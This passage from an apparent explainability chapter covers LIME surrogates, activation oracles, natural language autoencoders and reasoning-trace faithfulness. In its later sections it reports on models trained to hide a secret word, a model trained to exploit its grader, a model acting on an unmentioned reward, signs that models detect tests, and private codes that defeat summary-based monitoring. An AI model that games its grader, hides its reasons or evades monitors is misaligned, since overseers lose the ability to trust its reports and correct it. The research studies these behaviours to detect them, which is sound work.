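| no professor's line | 1/2 | 0.10 | 0.116 |
| no Venus line | 1/2 | 0.88 | 0.896 |
| neither line | 1/16 | 0.45 | 0.320 |

The surrogate is close to the model on the first three prompts and far off on the last, which has little weight in the fit. With equal weights, the two lines would get scores of 0.515 and −0.265, the same as their Shapley values. With a very small $\sigma$, the scores approach the deletion scores, 0.60 and −0.18. The model is the same in every case, so what a LIME score means depends partly on the choice of neighbourhood.

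A surrogate can also fit a neighbourhood well on average but poorly at its centre. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, fitted surrogates around 50 points at a small network's decision boundary between two classes. The mean squared error was 0.109 close to these points but 0.054 over the whole neighbourhood. The larger error had little effect on the average because only 4.3 percent of the test inputs lay that close. Unlike LIME, these surrogates gave no extra weight to nearby inputs.

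Burger also used LIME's fitting procedure to explain a model's outputs for 250 people in census data. Drawing a second sample of inputs in the same way changed the top-ranked feature in 8 percent of cases. Shuffling the sampled values, which breaks the connections between features, changed it in 16 to 20 percent, although the surrogates' error on similar real people stayed almost the same. Surrogates can therefore match a model about equally well and still give different top-ranked features.

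### High fidelity with the wrong feature

Suppose a lender's model refuses applicants whose income minus yearly debt payments is below 15,000. Whether they rent or own their home has no effect. A real model would be far more complicated, but this one lets us check whether a summary is true. An analyst who knows only the inputs and outputs for 1,000 applicants proposes a surrogate that refuses renters and accepts everyone else.

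| | Model refuses | Model approves |
|---|---|---|
| Rents | 380 | 20 |
| Owns | 30 | 570 |

The surrogate agrees with the model on 950 applicants, so its fidelity is 0.95. But it is a false account of how the model decides, because the model never uses housing. Its rule matches the model's decisions only because renters in this group tend to have low incomes. If we intervene by switching every applicant between renting and owning, and change nothing else, the model's decisions all stay the same and the surrogate's all reverse, so the two agree on only 50 applicants.

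Now suppose that a second surrogate, which refuses everyone with an income below 20,000, also agrees with the model on 950 applicants. It leaves out debts, but most applicants pay about 5,000 a year on them, and for someone who pays exactly that, the rule and the model are equivalent. Switching the housing doesn't affect this surrogate's fidelity. It is much closer than the renter rule to what the model does, but the original 1,000 outputs give no reason to prefer it.

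Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that even a surrogate with perfect fidelity can be misleading. If all refused applicants rented and all others owned, for example, the renter rule would match every decision and still be wrong about the reason. Lakkaraju and Bastani also tested whether a surrogate could mislead experts in law and criminal justice. They built a bail model that used race and gender, and a surrogate that instead used features such as earlier time in jail. The experts were 9.8 times more likely to trust the model if they saw the surrogate than if they saw the model itself.

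Language models show a similar gap between outputs and reasons. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) asked whether an open language model can stand in for a closed one whose internals researchers can't inspect. They compared eleven models on yes-or-no questions about short texts. For the median pair, one model's outputs accounted for 72 percent of the variation in the other's, but the effects of deleting single sentences on one model's outputs accounted for only 45 percent of the variation in those effects on the other's. Some of the agreement on outputs arises because both models answer correctly.

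### Rudin's objection

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that explanations of this kind "must be wrong":

1. If a surrogate matched the model on every input, people could use the surrogate and would not need the model.
2. So if they still need the model, the surrogate differs from it on some inputs.
3. People can't know whether the explanation is correct in the case before them.
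4. So they can trust neither the explanation nor the model.

The first step is right about outputs. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes methods that require the surrogate to match the model on every input in the domain of interest. If such a surrogate is also readable, the original model is no longer needed. But the surrogate could still reach its outputs by different steps from the model's, like the two programs that add up the numbers from 1 to $n$.

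Anyone who can run both models on an applicant's file can check whether they agree about that applicant, but not whether the surrogate gives the right reason. Rudin considers wrong reasons the more important problem. Her example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS's scores, found that the linear model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin replies that COMPAS might use only features such as age and criminal history, which are correlated with race. If she is right, the linear model wrongly suggested that COMPAS used race. In the bail experiment, the surrogate instead hid the original model's use of race.

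Rudin recommends that people make high-stakes decisions with interpretable models, which are simple enough to follow directly. She reports that three rules based on age and past crimes predict re-arrest as accurately as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 inputs. Where an interpretable model is as accurate as a complex one, it is hard to justify using the complex one and explaining it with a surrogate. But nobody has a short list of rules that can replace a large language model, so people still need summaries of those models.

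She also wants people to call surrogates "summaries of predictions" or "trends" instead of explanations. As a summary, the renter rule can be restated truthfully as "the model refused 95 percent of renters and 5 percent of owners." This describes the model's outputs for these applicants, not whether renting led to any refusal.

### Surrogates as idealisations

The philosopher Will Fleisher replies that many useful scientific models are false. An idealisation is a deliberate falsehood that serves understanding. The ideal gas law, for example, treats gas particles as if they never interacted. They do interact, but at low pressure and high temperature the interactions barely affect how pressure, volume and temperature are related, and ignoring them makes the relation easier to see. According to Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, Fleisher argues that methods such as LIME idealise in the same way, by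 simplifying the model, picking out the inputs that make a difference, and focusing on one causal pattern among many.

The income rule fits this description well. It treats all applicants as if they paid 5,000 a year on their debts, which is false of many of them but rarely affects the decision. If Fleisher is right, a surrogate can still give understanding even if its output is occasionally wrong or it uses a different calculation from the model. That answers Rudin's claim in principle, but it doesn't settle whether any particular surrogate succeeds, since the renter rule is also simple.

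Sullivan takes up that question with a failed idealisation from the Netherlands. To save computation, a government model of nitrogen pollution assumed that nitrogen travels only five kilometres from roads but much further from farms. The model therefore overstated farms' share of the pollution, and the assumption was later dropped. Unlike the gas law, the assumption distorted something that mattered to the question people used the model to answer.

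Her framework sets conditions for a legitimate idealisation:

- **Purpose.** The explanation has a purpose that suits the situation, such as understanding a decision or learning how to reverse it.
- **Practice.** There is a justified way of choosing what to distort. Sullivan mostly works with minimalist idealisation, which distorts only what makes no difference to the outcome.
- **Ideals and rules.** The values behind the practice become a definite test, and the surrogate passes it.
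- **Presentation.** Users understand what the explanation is for and where its limits lie.

The conditions also have to fit together, so a test suited to one purpose can't justify an explanation given for another.

For minimalist idealisation, Sullivan considers two tests that apply directly to the loan surrogates. "Map" requires the surrogate to give the same output as the model for every input. "Elimination" requires that removing the inputs the surrogate treats as irrelevant doesn't change the model's decision. In the table, removing an input means setting it to a typical value (24,000 for income and 5,000 for debts).

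| Test | Renter rule | Income rule |
|---|---|---|
| Map | holds for 950 of 1,000 | holds for 950 of 1,000 |
| Elimination | holds for 590 of 1,000 | holds for 950 of 1,000 |

The renter rule treats income and debts as irrelevant. With typical values for both, the model approves everyone, so all 410 refusals disappear. The income rule treats only debts and housing as irrelevant, and removing them changes 50 decisions. Both rules fail the strict tests. Sullivan also considers weaker tests, in which a rule only has to hold with a probability above some threshold. At a threshold of 0.9, both rules pass the map test, but only the income rule passes the elimination test.

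Whether 0.9 is high enough depends on the purpose. The income rule may be enough for a manager who wants an overview of the lender's decisions. But it can't explain why an applicant with an income of 26,000 and debt payments of 12,000 is refused, and giving that applicant the rule as the reason would be deceptive.

Sullivan concludes that leading methods often fail her conditions. In one comparison she cites, the best method agreed with the model about 85 percent of the time, and LIME often did worse. Other researchers built models for which LIME and SHAP concealed the most important feature. Methods that advise people how to reverse a decision often ignore how one feature affects another in the world, so the advice may be unrealistic. The evidence is partly indirect, because Sullivan knew of no experiment that applied the elimination test, and she assumes that the methods aim at minimalist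 idealisation. As one remedy, she suggests using several methods together, much as chemists use two incompatible models of chemical bonds, although it is unclear how to combine explanations that conflict.

### Which falsehoods a summary may contain

A surrogate implies more than its author means to claim. The income rule is false as a list of everything the model uses, because it omits debts, but true as an approximate account of most decisions. The author therefore has to state which questions the summary should answer and for which inputs. A falsehood is acceptable if correcting it would not materially change those answers. The renter rule is good for identifying which of these applicants the model refuses, but bad for predicting whether a given applicant would be approved if they owned a home.

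*Scientific Theory of a Black-Box* (2026) proposes a stricter standard, under which a surrogate must reproduce the model's output on every available observation but need not guarantee a match on any others. The income rule would fail this standard until someone added its 50 exceptions, but the renter rule would pass in any dataset where the refused applicants are exactly the renters. The standard is therefore too strict for idealisations, and meeting it does not show which inputs the model uses.

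A summary can also be true of the model but false of the world, or the reverse. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (Oh and Jin, 2026) argues that even a perfect account of a perfectly accurate model would not show that the phenomenon works as the model does. In Liu and Yang's experiment, GPT-6 Astra listed 601 unexpected relationships in eight of the stroke models. Only 11 percent held in later patients, compared with 6 percent of randomly chosen relationships. *Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) reports surrogates that matched a network closely but predicted outcomes worse than a linear model trained on the data.

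### What a summary must disclose

Ribeiro and colleagues suggested showing users an estimate of how faithful a LIME explanation is. But a single fidelity score can be misleading. If a model refuses 5 percent of applicants, a surrogate that approves everyone has a fidelity of 0.95 but is wrong about every refusal. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, describes measuring fidelity separately for each class, which would reveal this failure.

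*Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) recommends reporting how the neighbourhood was defined, what share of cases has an acceptable local fit, and where a global surrogate is unreliable. Burger adds the error at the explained input, how stable the explanation is under new samples, and whether the sampled inputs are possible. In one of Burger's tests, about 73 percent of the inputs from a common sampling method broke physical constraints, mostly because they contained negative capital gains or losses.

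In the loan case, a summary that names the features behind a decision should also report what happened when someone changed those features and ran the model again. That check distinguished the two surrogates when their fidelity could not. For the income rule, an adequate summary could read: "The model mostly refuses applicants with incomes below 20,000. It also subtracts debt payments from income, and this rule assumes those payments are 5,000 for everyone. The rule matched 950 of 1,000 decisions, but it is unreliable for incomes near 20,000 and for unusually large debts. Changing only whether applicants rent or own made no difference."

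## Written summaries of a model's internal activity

Researchers fit surrogates to a model's outputs, while its activations are evidence about the process that produces those outputs. Each activation is a list of thousands of numbers, which researchers can turn into words in several ways. Each way comes with a method of scoring the resulting text, but a text can score well without being true.

### Labels for neurons and features

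A neuron is a unit of the network that holds a single number, its activity, which changes with the input. To label a neuron, a person or a language model reads the texts on which it was most active and writes down what they have in common. Someone then uses the label to predict how active the neuron will be on other text. The closer the predictions are to the recorded activity, the higher the label's score. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) recounts that researchers at OpenAI first automated this process for GPT-2, an early language model.

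Many researchers think that one neuron often helps represent many different things, so they also label features, which are directions in the space of activations. A sparse autoencoder finds these directions by learning to rebuild each activation from only a few of them. Its training doesn't reward directions that people can name, so researchers label them afterwards, using the same procedure they use for neurons.

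The score measures how well a label predicts the activity, and several labels can predict it equally well. Šekrst and Geld imagine an internal state that is active whenever a prompt mentions Dallas, Houston or El Paso. "Texas", "one of these three cities" and "a large city in the southern United States" all fit, and researchers could tell them apart only by testing other text, such as a passage about Atlanta or a small Texan town. Even a label that predicted the activity perfectly would describe only when the state is active. Researchers have to intervene on the state to find out what the model does with it, as Lindsey and colleagues did when they replaced Texas with California inside the model.

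### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, give it prompts such as "Layer 18: ? ? Is this a positive sentiment?", where each of the first two question marks is a placeholder for one activation. After the oracle's second layer, a program rescales the activation $v$ to the length of the oracle's own activation $h$ at the placeholder, and adds it:

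$$h' = h + \|h\| \frac{v}{\|v\|}$$

The oracle then writes its answer in the usual way. It learns this from about a million examples with known answers. Some questions are about a model's instructions, some ask for a classification of the text, and others ask for the words just before or after the activations.

A demanding test uses models trained to give hints about a secret word without ever writing it. The word appears in neither the prompt nor the reply, so an oracle has to infer it from the activations. Karvonen and colleagues' oracle named the right word 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier interpretability method.

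That still leaves many wrong answers, and they look just like the right ones. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, tested four oracles on this task and found them correct in 17 to 65 percent of samples. They also asked each oracle to rate its confidence from 0 to 100, but the ratings didn't help separate correct answers from incorrect ones. For a model that was hiding the word "blue", the oracle rated both a correct and an incorrect answer at 100. Asking the same question twenty times and counting how often the answer came back worked much better. The correct answer had 75 percent agreement and the incorrect one had 10 percent.

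### Natural language autoencoders

Oracles need training questions with known answers, and nobody has such answers for most of what people want to know about a model. The natural language autoencoder that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues published in May 2026 avoids this requirement. Its two parts, described earlier, are both copies of the model. The verbaliser receives an activation $h$ inside a fixed prompt and writes a summary $z$, which is a few short paragraphs long. The reconstructor runs only up to the layer where the researchers recorded $h$, and estimates $h$ from $z$.

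If $AV$ is the verbaliser and $AR$ the reconstructor, both are trained to reduce the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\,\mathbb{E}_{z \sim AV(\cdot \mid h)}\big[\|h - AR(z)\|^2\big]$$

The usual score is the fraction of variance explained. It compares this loss with the error of always guessing the average activation $\bar{h}$:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}_h\big[\|h - \bar{h}\|^2\big]}$$

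If guessing the average gives an error of 0.8 and the reconstructor's error is 0.2, the score is $1 - 0.2/0.8 = 0.75$. The formula compares lists of numbers without checking any of the summary's statements, so this score doesn't mean that 75 percent of the summary is true.

The loss does not require the summaries to be readable English. To make them readable, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both copies on summaries that another model, Claude Opus 4.5, had written of the text before each activation. They also penalised the verbaliser for moving far from that starting point. The score was typically 0.3 to 0.4 after this first stage and 0.6 to 0.8 at the end. Paraphrasing the summaries or translating them into French lowered the score only slightly, so the reconstructor probably relied on their ordinary meaning rather than a hidden code.

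Their best-known test uses a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The summary at the end of the first line already contained the word "rabbit", which suggested that the model was planning its rhyme. To check this, the researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the summary. The reconstructor turned both versions of the summary into activations, and the researchers added the scaled difference between them to the model's activation at the line break. This intervention succeeded about half the time, with second lines such as "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". Other completions were odd, including "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

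The summaries also contain many confabulations, which are fluent but false statements about the thing explained. One summary of a text about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the text didn't mention. This error is typical in that false claims were usually close to the subject, and broad claims about the theme were true more often than details. Claims that recurred in the summaries of neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore advise reading the summaries for themes and checking anything important by another method.

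### Why reconstruction can't certify a summary

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, October 2026) proved that no reconstruction score can guarantee that a reader learns the truth from the summaries. For example, an autoencoder with accurate summaries could be changed so that "king" and "queen" are swapped in every summary and the reconstructor first swaps them back. The reconstructor would then be working from the same words as before, so every reconstruction would be the same, but a person reading the summaries would take every king for a queen.

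The proof covers any reversible change $\sigma$ to the texts. The new verbaliser writes $\sigma(z)$ instead of $z$, and the new reconstructor applies $\sigma^{-1}$ first. Together they do exactly what the old pair did:

$$(AR \circ \sigma^{-1}) \circ (\sigma \circ AV) = AR \circ AV$$

The reconstruction score measures only how well the autoencoder's two parts work together, one writing the summary and the other reconstructing the model's internal activity from it. If both parts changed what they used words to mean in the same way, the score would stay the same, but a reader who relied on the words' usual meanings would learn something different. Two autoencoders can therefore have the same score, however high, while one informs its readers and the other misleads them.

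The first stage of training teaches both copies ordinary English, so one could argue that nobody would end up with such an autoencoder by accident. Denamganaï accepts that reconstruction and truth might still go together among the autoencoders that training actually produces, but cites evidence that the link is weak. Another group began training with implausible summaries. The resulting autoencoder explained 0.68 of the variance, compared with 0.70 for a normal one, although a language model judged only 0.7 percent of its claims plausible, compared with 7.6 percent for the normal one.

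Something like the swapped words has also appeared without being planned. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, trained small autoencoders on artificial stories and marketplace scenes whose facts were all known. In all five standard runs, the pair developed a private code, meaning false wording that the reconstructor had learned to rely on. A reconstructor trained separately from the pair relied far less on these false claims but still relied on the true ones.

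Replacing the reconstructor in this way is a good test for private codes. Denamganaï tried it on two released autoencoders. For Qwen2.5-7B, the reconstructor trained with the verbaliser did no better than one trained separately, and for Gemma-3-12B it did better only with some wordings.

### Telling true accounts from close rivals

Denamganaï also measured what readers can learn from the summaries of these two models, using 96 real conversations for Qwen and 93 for Gemma. For each conversation, a language model wrote short true accounts, such as what the user had asked for, and up to eight altered versions with one or two claims changed. An altered version might replace "trademark" with "copyright", for example. Another language model then had to pick the true account using only the autoencoder's summary.

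The score is the share of rivals that rank below the true account, so guessing gives 0.5. Since the wording of the accounts can give the answer away, Denamganaï repeated the test with the summary of a different conversation and used the result as a floor. The gain is the part of the distance from the floor to a perfect score that the right evidence covers:

$$\text{gain} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{floor}}{1 - \text{floor}}$$

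The table gives the results for Qwen. In the last column, the alternatives were true accounts of other conversations instead of close rivals.

| Evidence | Score against close rivals | Floor | Gain | Score against other conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the whole conversation | 0.999 | 0.603 | 99.7% | 0.970 |
| the summary | 0.615 | 0.563 | 12.0% | 0.857 |

Gemma's summaries did better, with a gain of about 25 percent. In both cases the summary is good evidence of which conversation the activation came from, but not of whether the user asked about trademarks or copyright.

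This result could occur even if the summaries were not mostly false, because a summary that leaves out the trademark question doesn't help the reader either. The verbaliser may not be at fault, since each summary describes one activation near the end of a conversation, and that activation may not hold such details. A linear probe, a simple formula fitted to read information directly from activations, gained only 17.3 percent, and its gain was not significant once the true account was reworded.

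Anyone who can read the conversation can answer these questions without a summary. Summaries would be more valuable for questions that the text leaves open, such as whether a hint caused an answer. Denamganaï tested this with multiple-choice questions that the models answered with a single letter. Suppose a model answers B without a hint. If the prompt then says that a professor favours D and the model answers D, the hint changed the answer. If the professor favours B and the model still answers B, it didn't. In both cases, the hint names the letter the model chose, so telling them apart requires the answer given without a hint.

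The activations contained the information, since a linear probe could tell the cases apart with a score of 0.72 to 0.73 for Qwen and 0.76 to 0.87 for Gemma, where 0.5 is chance. But none of the 465 summaries for Qwen or the 630 for Gemma mentioned a hint. They described the question, its topic and the moment of answering, and all of them were less informative than the invented summary of the planet prompt. Readers who used them to decide whether the hint had caused the answer gained at most 8 percent over their floors.

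Denamganaï used summaries from only one position, just before the answer, so summaries from earlier tokens might have mentioned the hint. The models also wrote no reasoning trace. Hint tests on traces differ from this one because the words in a trace can affect the answer.

### Claims that reconstruction doesn't depend on

Dingeto tested claims in the summaries from the released Qwen autoencoder by changing one claim at a time, for example from "Harvard" to "Princeton", and checking whether the reconstruction got worse. The original summaries scored 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Changing a claim lowered the score by more than 0.05 for only about 2 percent of the 1,517 specific claims.

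The 2 percent is a lower bound, because the test isn't very sensitive. In a control, a similar test recovered a topic known to be in the activation only 28 percent of the time. Even if the true share were four times as high, more than nine in ten claims would make no real difference to the score. The score changed little under paraphrasing but fell sharply when Dingeto hid the content words, which suggests that it depends on the general subject.

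So most false details don't hurt the verbaliser's performance, and some may even improve it. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the text reads "Jonn Hart is a stage name his real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell". The summary gave the man's full name as Kristopher Ellis and then as Tracy Ellzell. Both names are wrong, but they convey that the text is giving a person's real name, which probably helped the reconstructor.

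Lek and colleagues compared every claim in such summaries with the text before the activation. In four released autoencoders, 76 to 93 percent of the claims had no support in the text or contradicted it. They also retrained autoencoders for three open models and found that unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved. The correlations ranged from 0.78 to 0.96, although their index also counted writing defects such as repetition. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found a roughly constant rate of false claims. Neither group found the decline in false claims that one might expect because removing true claims harms reconstruction more than removing false ones.

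These rates overstate how much of the summaries is false about the model. A comparison with the text would count "rabbit" as unsupported because the word doesn't appear in the first line of the couplet, yet it was the most interesting thing in the summary. The summaries also became more useful as they became less reliable. Given only the summary, a language model could pick the true continuation of the text from ten candidates at least 96 percent of the time.

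Part of the problem is that training can fail to reward true information. Lek and colleagues imagine an activation that is equally likely to point north, south, east or west. The summary "east or west" is true and rules out half the possibilities. But east and west average to zero, just as all four directions do, so the reconstructor's best single guess is no better than before and the verbaliser gets no reward. In their alternative method, the reconstructor instead cleans up a noisy copy of the activation, and "east or west" helps it do so. On three models, this method kept much of the gain in usefulness while slowing the growth of unsupported claims.

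### What verbalisers add to the input text

If a summary only repeats the prompt, people could read the prompt instead. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) compared two older activation verbalisers with a language model that received only the text. The questions were about facts such as a country's currency. The better verbaliser answered 64 percent correctly for one model and 61 percent for another, while the language model answered 64 and 68 percent correctly. In another experiment, the verbaliser had information that the model under study lacked, and it often reported this information as the content of the activation.

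Li and colleagues show that such benchmarks can't establish that a verbaliser reveals anything internal. The secret-word test is better because the word isn't in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report a similar result for a model deliberately trained to exploit errors in the system that graded it. A language model acting as an auditor could use the autoencoder to identify this hidden aim without access to the training data.

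In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (November 2026) tested the model Qwen3-8B on ordinary text, asking it to guess a blogger's age group, the period of a book and the native language of an essay's author. They worded each question in 32 ways, and for almost every wording the model did better with summaries of its own activations than with the text itself.

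If the model's only evidence about the author is the text, the summaries can't contain more information about the author than the text does, but they can make that information easier to use. How much they add therefore depends on the reader. Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model, was much more accurate than Qwen3-8B from the text alone. The verbaliser may also have added information of its own, as in Li and colleagues' experiment, because its first training summaries came from another stronger model.

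Bazzani and Mossing also improved the autoencoder. Their verbaliser receives activations from 28 layers instead of one, plus a weighted average of activations from earlier tokens. In a short final stage, a language model rewards claims it can verify and penalises false ones. The new version did better on most of their tests, and its claims about the text were substantially more accurate.

Checking facts throughout training had worked less well, because the verbaliser became vague. For an announcement by a university's Korean language programme, the ordinary summary wrongly mentioned UC Berkeley and Loyola Chicago. The verbaliser trained to avoid false claims described an "academic event or presentation announcement involving Korean language or cultural participation". This is true, but much of it would fit thousands of other texts.

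On one task, judging whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer, the summaries became no more useful with the new design or with training beyond an early point. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done without the hint. Denamganaï found such information with probes, though in other models and with other hints. Probing the activations that Bazzani and Mossing used would show whether the information is missing or the verbaliser fails to express it.

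### Identifying an activation and explaining it

Šekrst and Geld argue that these summaries identify an activation without explaining it. Their example is a summary that reads, in effect, "active on words like 'sorry' and 'unfortunately'; the model is deciding to soften bad news". Only the second half is an explanation, but the first half may be all the reconstructor needs to find the right activation. If so, the second half could be deleted or replaced with a false explanation without changing the reconstruction score. A good score is therefore not evidence that the explanation is correct.

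This objection to the score is correct. The distinction is less clear in the summaries themselves, because a statement about what the model will do next can also identify the activation, as "rabbit" does in the couplet. The objection also doesn't apply to claims in a summary that have passed a test other than reconstruction.

The edited rhyme is such a test, since it changed the model's activation and then its output. But adding a "mouse" direction might make any model more likely to write "mouse", whether or not it had planned a rhyme. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment without this weakness. They asked Claude Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but a line in its instructions indicated that even numbers earn a reward. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. They then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the summary and added the resulting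 difference to the activation. This increased the share of odd answers more than a random change to the activation did, although the edit didn't tell the model to choose odd numbers. The behaviour is fragile, however, and they couldn't reproduce it through the public version of the model.

They conclude that the summary captures what the model believes about the reward. Šekrst and Geld reply that the added difference might work like a new instruction that even numbers are penalised. The state could be a belief, a representation of the instructions or a disposition towards certain outputs, and all three would respond in the same way. This is a good objection to the word "belief", but it does not rule out the narrower causal claim that information about the reward at this token can affect the choice of number, which goes beyond identifying the activation.

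The same problem arises when people use summaries to check whether a model suspects it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found more signs of suspicion in the summaries of test transcripts than in those of real use, and fewer when they made the tests more realistic. Šekrst and Geld object that the same pattern would appear if the model's internal state only registered that a prompt was artificial. Prompts that are artificial but obviously not tests could help distinguish these explanations.

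The practical side of their argument is harder to answer. People most want summaries for detecting hidden aims and deception, but in those cases there is usually no record of the truth to check a summary against. Researchers can still test the summary by intervening on the model, but they first have to derive a definite prediction from it, and this extra work removes much of the summary's convenience.

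### Checking a summary claim by claim

A summary contains several kinds of claims, so no single score can establish that all of it is correct. The table separates the claims a reader might take from the invented summary of the planet prompt.

| Claim | What has to be true | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt is an astronomy quiz with four options. | The prompt has this content. | Read the prompt. |
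| A Harvard professor endorsed B. | The prompt has this content, which it doesn't, since the professor is from Stanford. | Read the prompt. |
| The activation contains the information that a professor endorsed B. | The activation differs reliably between prompts with and without such an endorsement. | Fit a probe on many such prompts and test it on new ones. |
| The model will probably answer B. | B has a high probability at this point. | Run the model many times. |
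| The model uses the endorsement to arrive at B. | Changing this information in the activation changes how often the model answers B. | Intervene on the activation and compare with a random change of the same size. |

A summary can fail one check and pass another. For example, it may name the wrong university but correctly say that the model uses the endorsement. Šekrst and Geld propose printing claims that identify the activation separately from claims about what it does, and labelling the second kind as hypotheses until an intervention has tested them. They also propose publishing the rate of false claims about the input as a minimum estimate of the error rate for claims that nobody can check. The warning is sensible, but errors about the input and errors about the process could occur at quite different rates.

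Avoiding false claims isn't enough, because "the model is processing text" is true of every activation. Denamganaï measures how informative a claim $c$ is by

$$I(c) = -\log \mu(c)$$

where $\mu(c)$ is the share of activations of which the claim is true. A claim that is true of all activations has a value of zero, and rarer truths have higher values. The vague summary of the Korean announcement gained accuracy at the expense of this quantity.

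A summary can also omit information that the model used. Denamganaï's summaries omitted the hints even for answers that a hint had changed. Before treating an omission as evidence that a model did not use some piece of information, researchers would have to show that the verbaliser usually reports such information when the model does use it.

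## What a reasoning trace can be correct about

Unlike an activation verbaliser's summary, a reasoning trace is part of the model's processing, because every token the model writes becomes part of the input for the next one. People also read the trace as a report on how the model reached its answer. A trace can succeed in either of these roles and fail in the other.

The program that adds the numbers from 1 to 4 with a running total can illustrate this if we also give it a notepad, on which it writes a number after each step until it outputs 10. The table compares three versions of the program.

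| What the program does | Notepad | Output if someone raises the last number on the notepad by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| reads each total back from the notepad | 1, 3, 6 | 11 |
| adds 10 before writing a total and subtracts 10 after reading it | 11, 13, 16 | 11 |
| keeps the totals in its own memory and never reads the notepad | 1, 3, 6 | 10 |

The notepad with 11, 13 and 16 works correctly as part of the computation, but a reader who mistakes these numbers for the running totals is wrong about all three. In the version that never reads its notepad, the numbers are an accurate report but do not affect the output.

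A language model has no separate memory that lasts from one token to the next, but it can still answer without using its trace, because the prompt remains in its input. If a question is easy enough, the model can work out the answer from the prompt just before giving it. This may not be possible for harder questions. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) explains that one pass through the layers has a fixed depth, while some problems need more steps as the input gets longer. Writing down intermediate results lets the next pass continue from them. In an idealised setting, a model that may write $t$ tokens can simulate any computation of $t$ steps.

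A trace can also improve a model's answers even when the meaning of its words plays no role. Some models solve problems they otherwise fail when they write meaningless filler, such as dots, before the answer, because the extra tokens allow more computation. Better answers with a trace are therefore not evidence that the model used the meaning of the trace.

### Four requirements applied to a triangle

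Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, set out four requirements for a faithful trace. They want the trace to be a correct causal abstraction, meaning a simpler causal model of the computation, so it may leave out unimportant operations. In their main example, a model has to find the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 cm. It calculates the hypotenuse as $\sqrt{5^2 + 12^2} = \sqrt{169} = 13$ and adds the three sides to get 30 cm.

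The last requirement, which Barez and colleagues call soundness, is listed in the table as validity because it concerns the quality of the argument. The false hint and the error of 16 are examples from Barez and colleagues.

| Requirement | Meaning | How the triangle trace could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Causal relevance | Each step makes a difference to the answer. | Someone changes 13 to 14 in the trace, and the model still answers 30. |
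| Causal dependence | The answer results from the written reasoning. | The prompt contains the false hint "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm". The model copies it as its last step and answers 32 without mentioning the hint. |
| Completeness | The trace includes every critical cause of the answer. | The model recognises 5, 12 and 13 as the sides of a well-known triangle, but the trace contains only the calculation. |
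| Validity | The reasoning meets the proper standards, such as those of logic. | The trace gives the longest side as 16, but the model later adds 13 without correcting the error. |

Anyone who followed the trace with the 16 literally would get 33. Barez and colleagues also count this trace as a failure of causal relevance and completeness, because the model must have obtained the 13 in a way it didn't write down.

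Readers can spot that error in the text, but they usually can't judge causal relevance by reading. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, had models finish their traces many times from different points to measure how each step changed the probability of the eventual answer. In one geometry problem, a step that mentioned a possible error in the setup and proposed checking again had no effect. A similar later step, about a possible error in the coordinates of one point, raised the probability from about 52 to 94 percent. Language models used to identify the important steps from the text alone beat a simple baseline but fell well short of the best achievable score.

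Interventions can mislead too. Barez and colleagues describe a model that still gives 12 as the square root of 144 after someone deletes the step "144 = 12 × 12", and conclude that the step had little causal effect. But they point out that networks often have several routes to the same result, and that one can take over when another is blocked. The deletion therefore shows that the step wasn't necessary, but the model may still have used it when it was there, just as both inputs to a maximum can have a deletion score of zero although the output depends on them.

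The false hint example is more clearly a failure of completeness than of causal dependence, because the trace leaves out the hint. Barez and colleagues treat it as a failure of causal dependence, because the 32 comes from the hint rather than the geometry. But the answer may well depend on the trace's last line. If someone changed that line to 31, the model might answer 31.

### Whether a faithful trace has to be valid

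Barez and colleagues write that validity is "not a strict requirement", because a model can reason incorrectly, but they contradict this by calling all four requirements jointly necessary. Suppose a model wrongly calculates the longest side of a triangle as the sum of the other two. It writes "5 + 12 = 17, so the perimeter is 5 + 12 + 17 = 34" and answers 34. Suppose also that interventions confirm this account, so that changing the 17 to 18 changes the answer to 35, and that nothing else important affected the answer. The trace then fails the validity requirement but meets the other three, and it accurately reports the model's incorrect reasoning. Replacing it with the correct calculation would make the trace valid, but it would no longer describe how the model reached its answer.

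They argue that validity matters because people sometimes want models whose processing follows sound, understandable steps, and an invalid trace can't represent such processing. That is true, but it only means that a faithful trace of a model that reasons well will be valid. If a trace is invalid, the trace may be unfaithful or the model may have reasoned badly. Nwadike and colleagues avoid this problem by evaluating faithfulness and validity separately.

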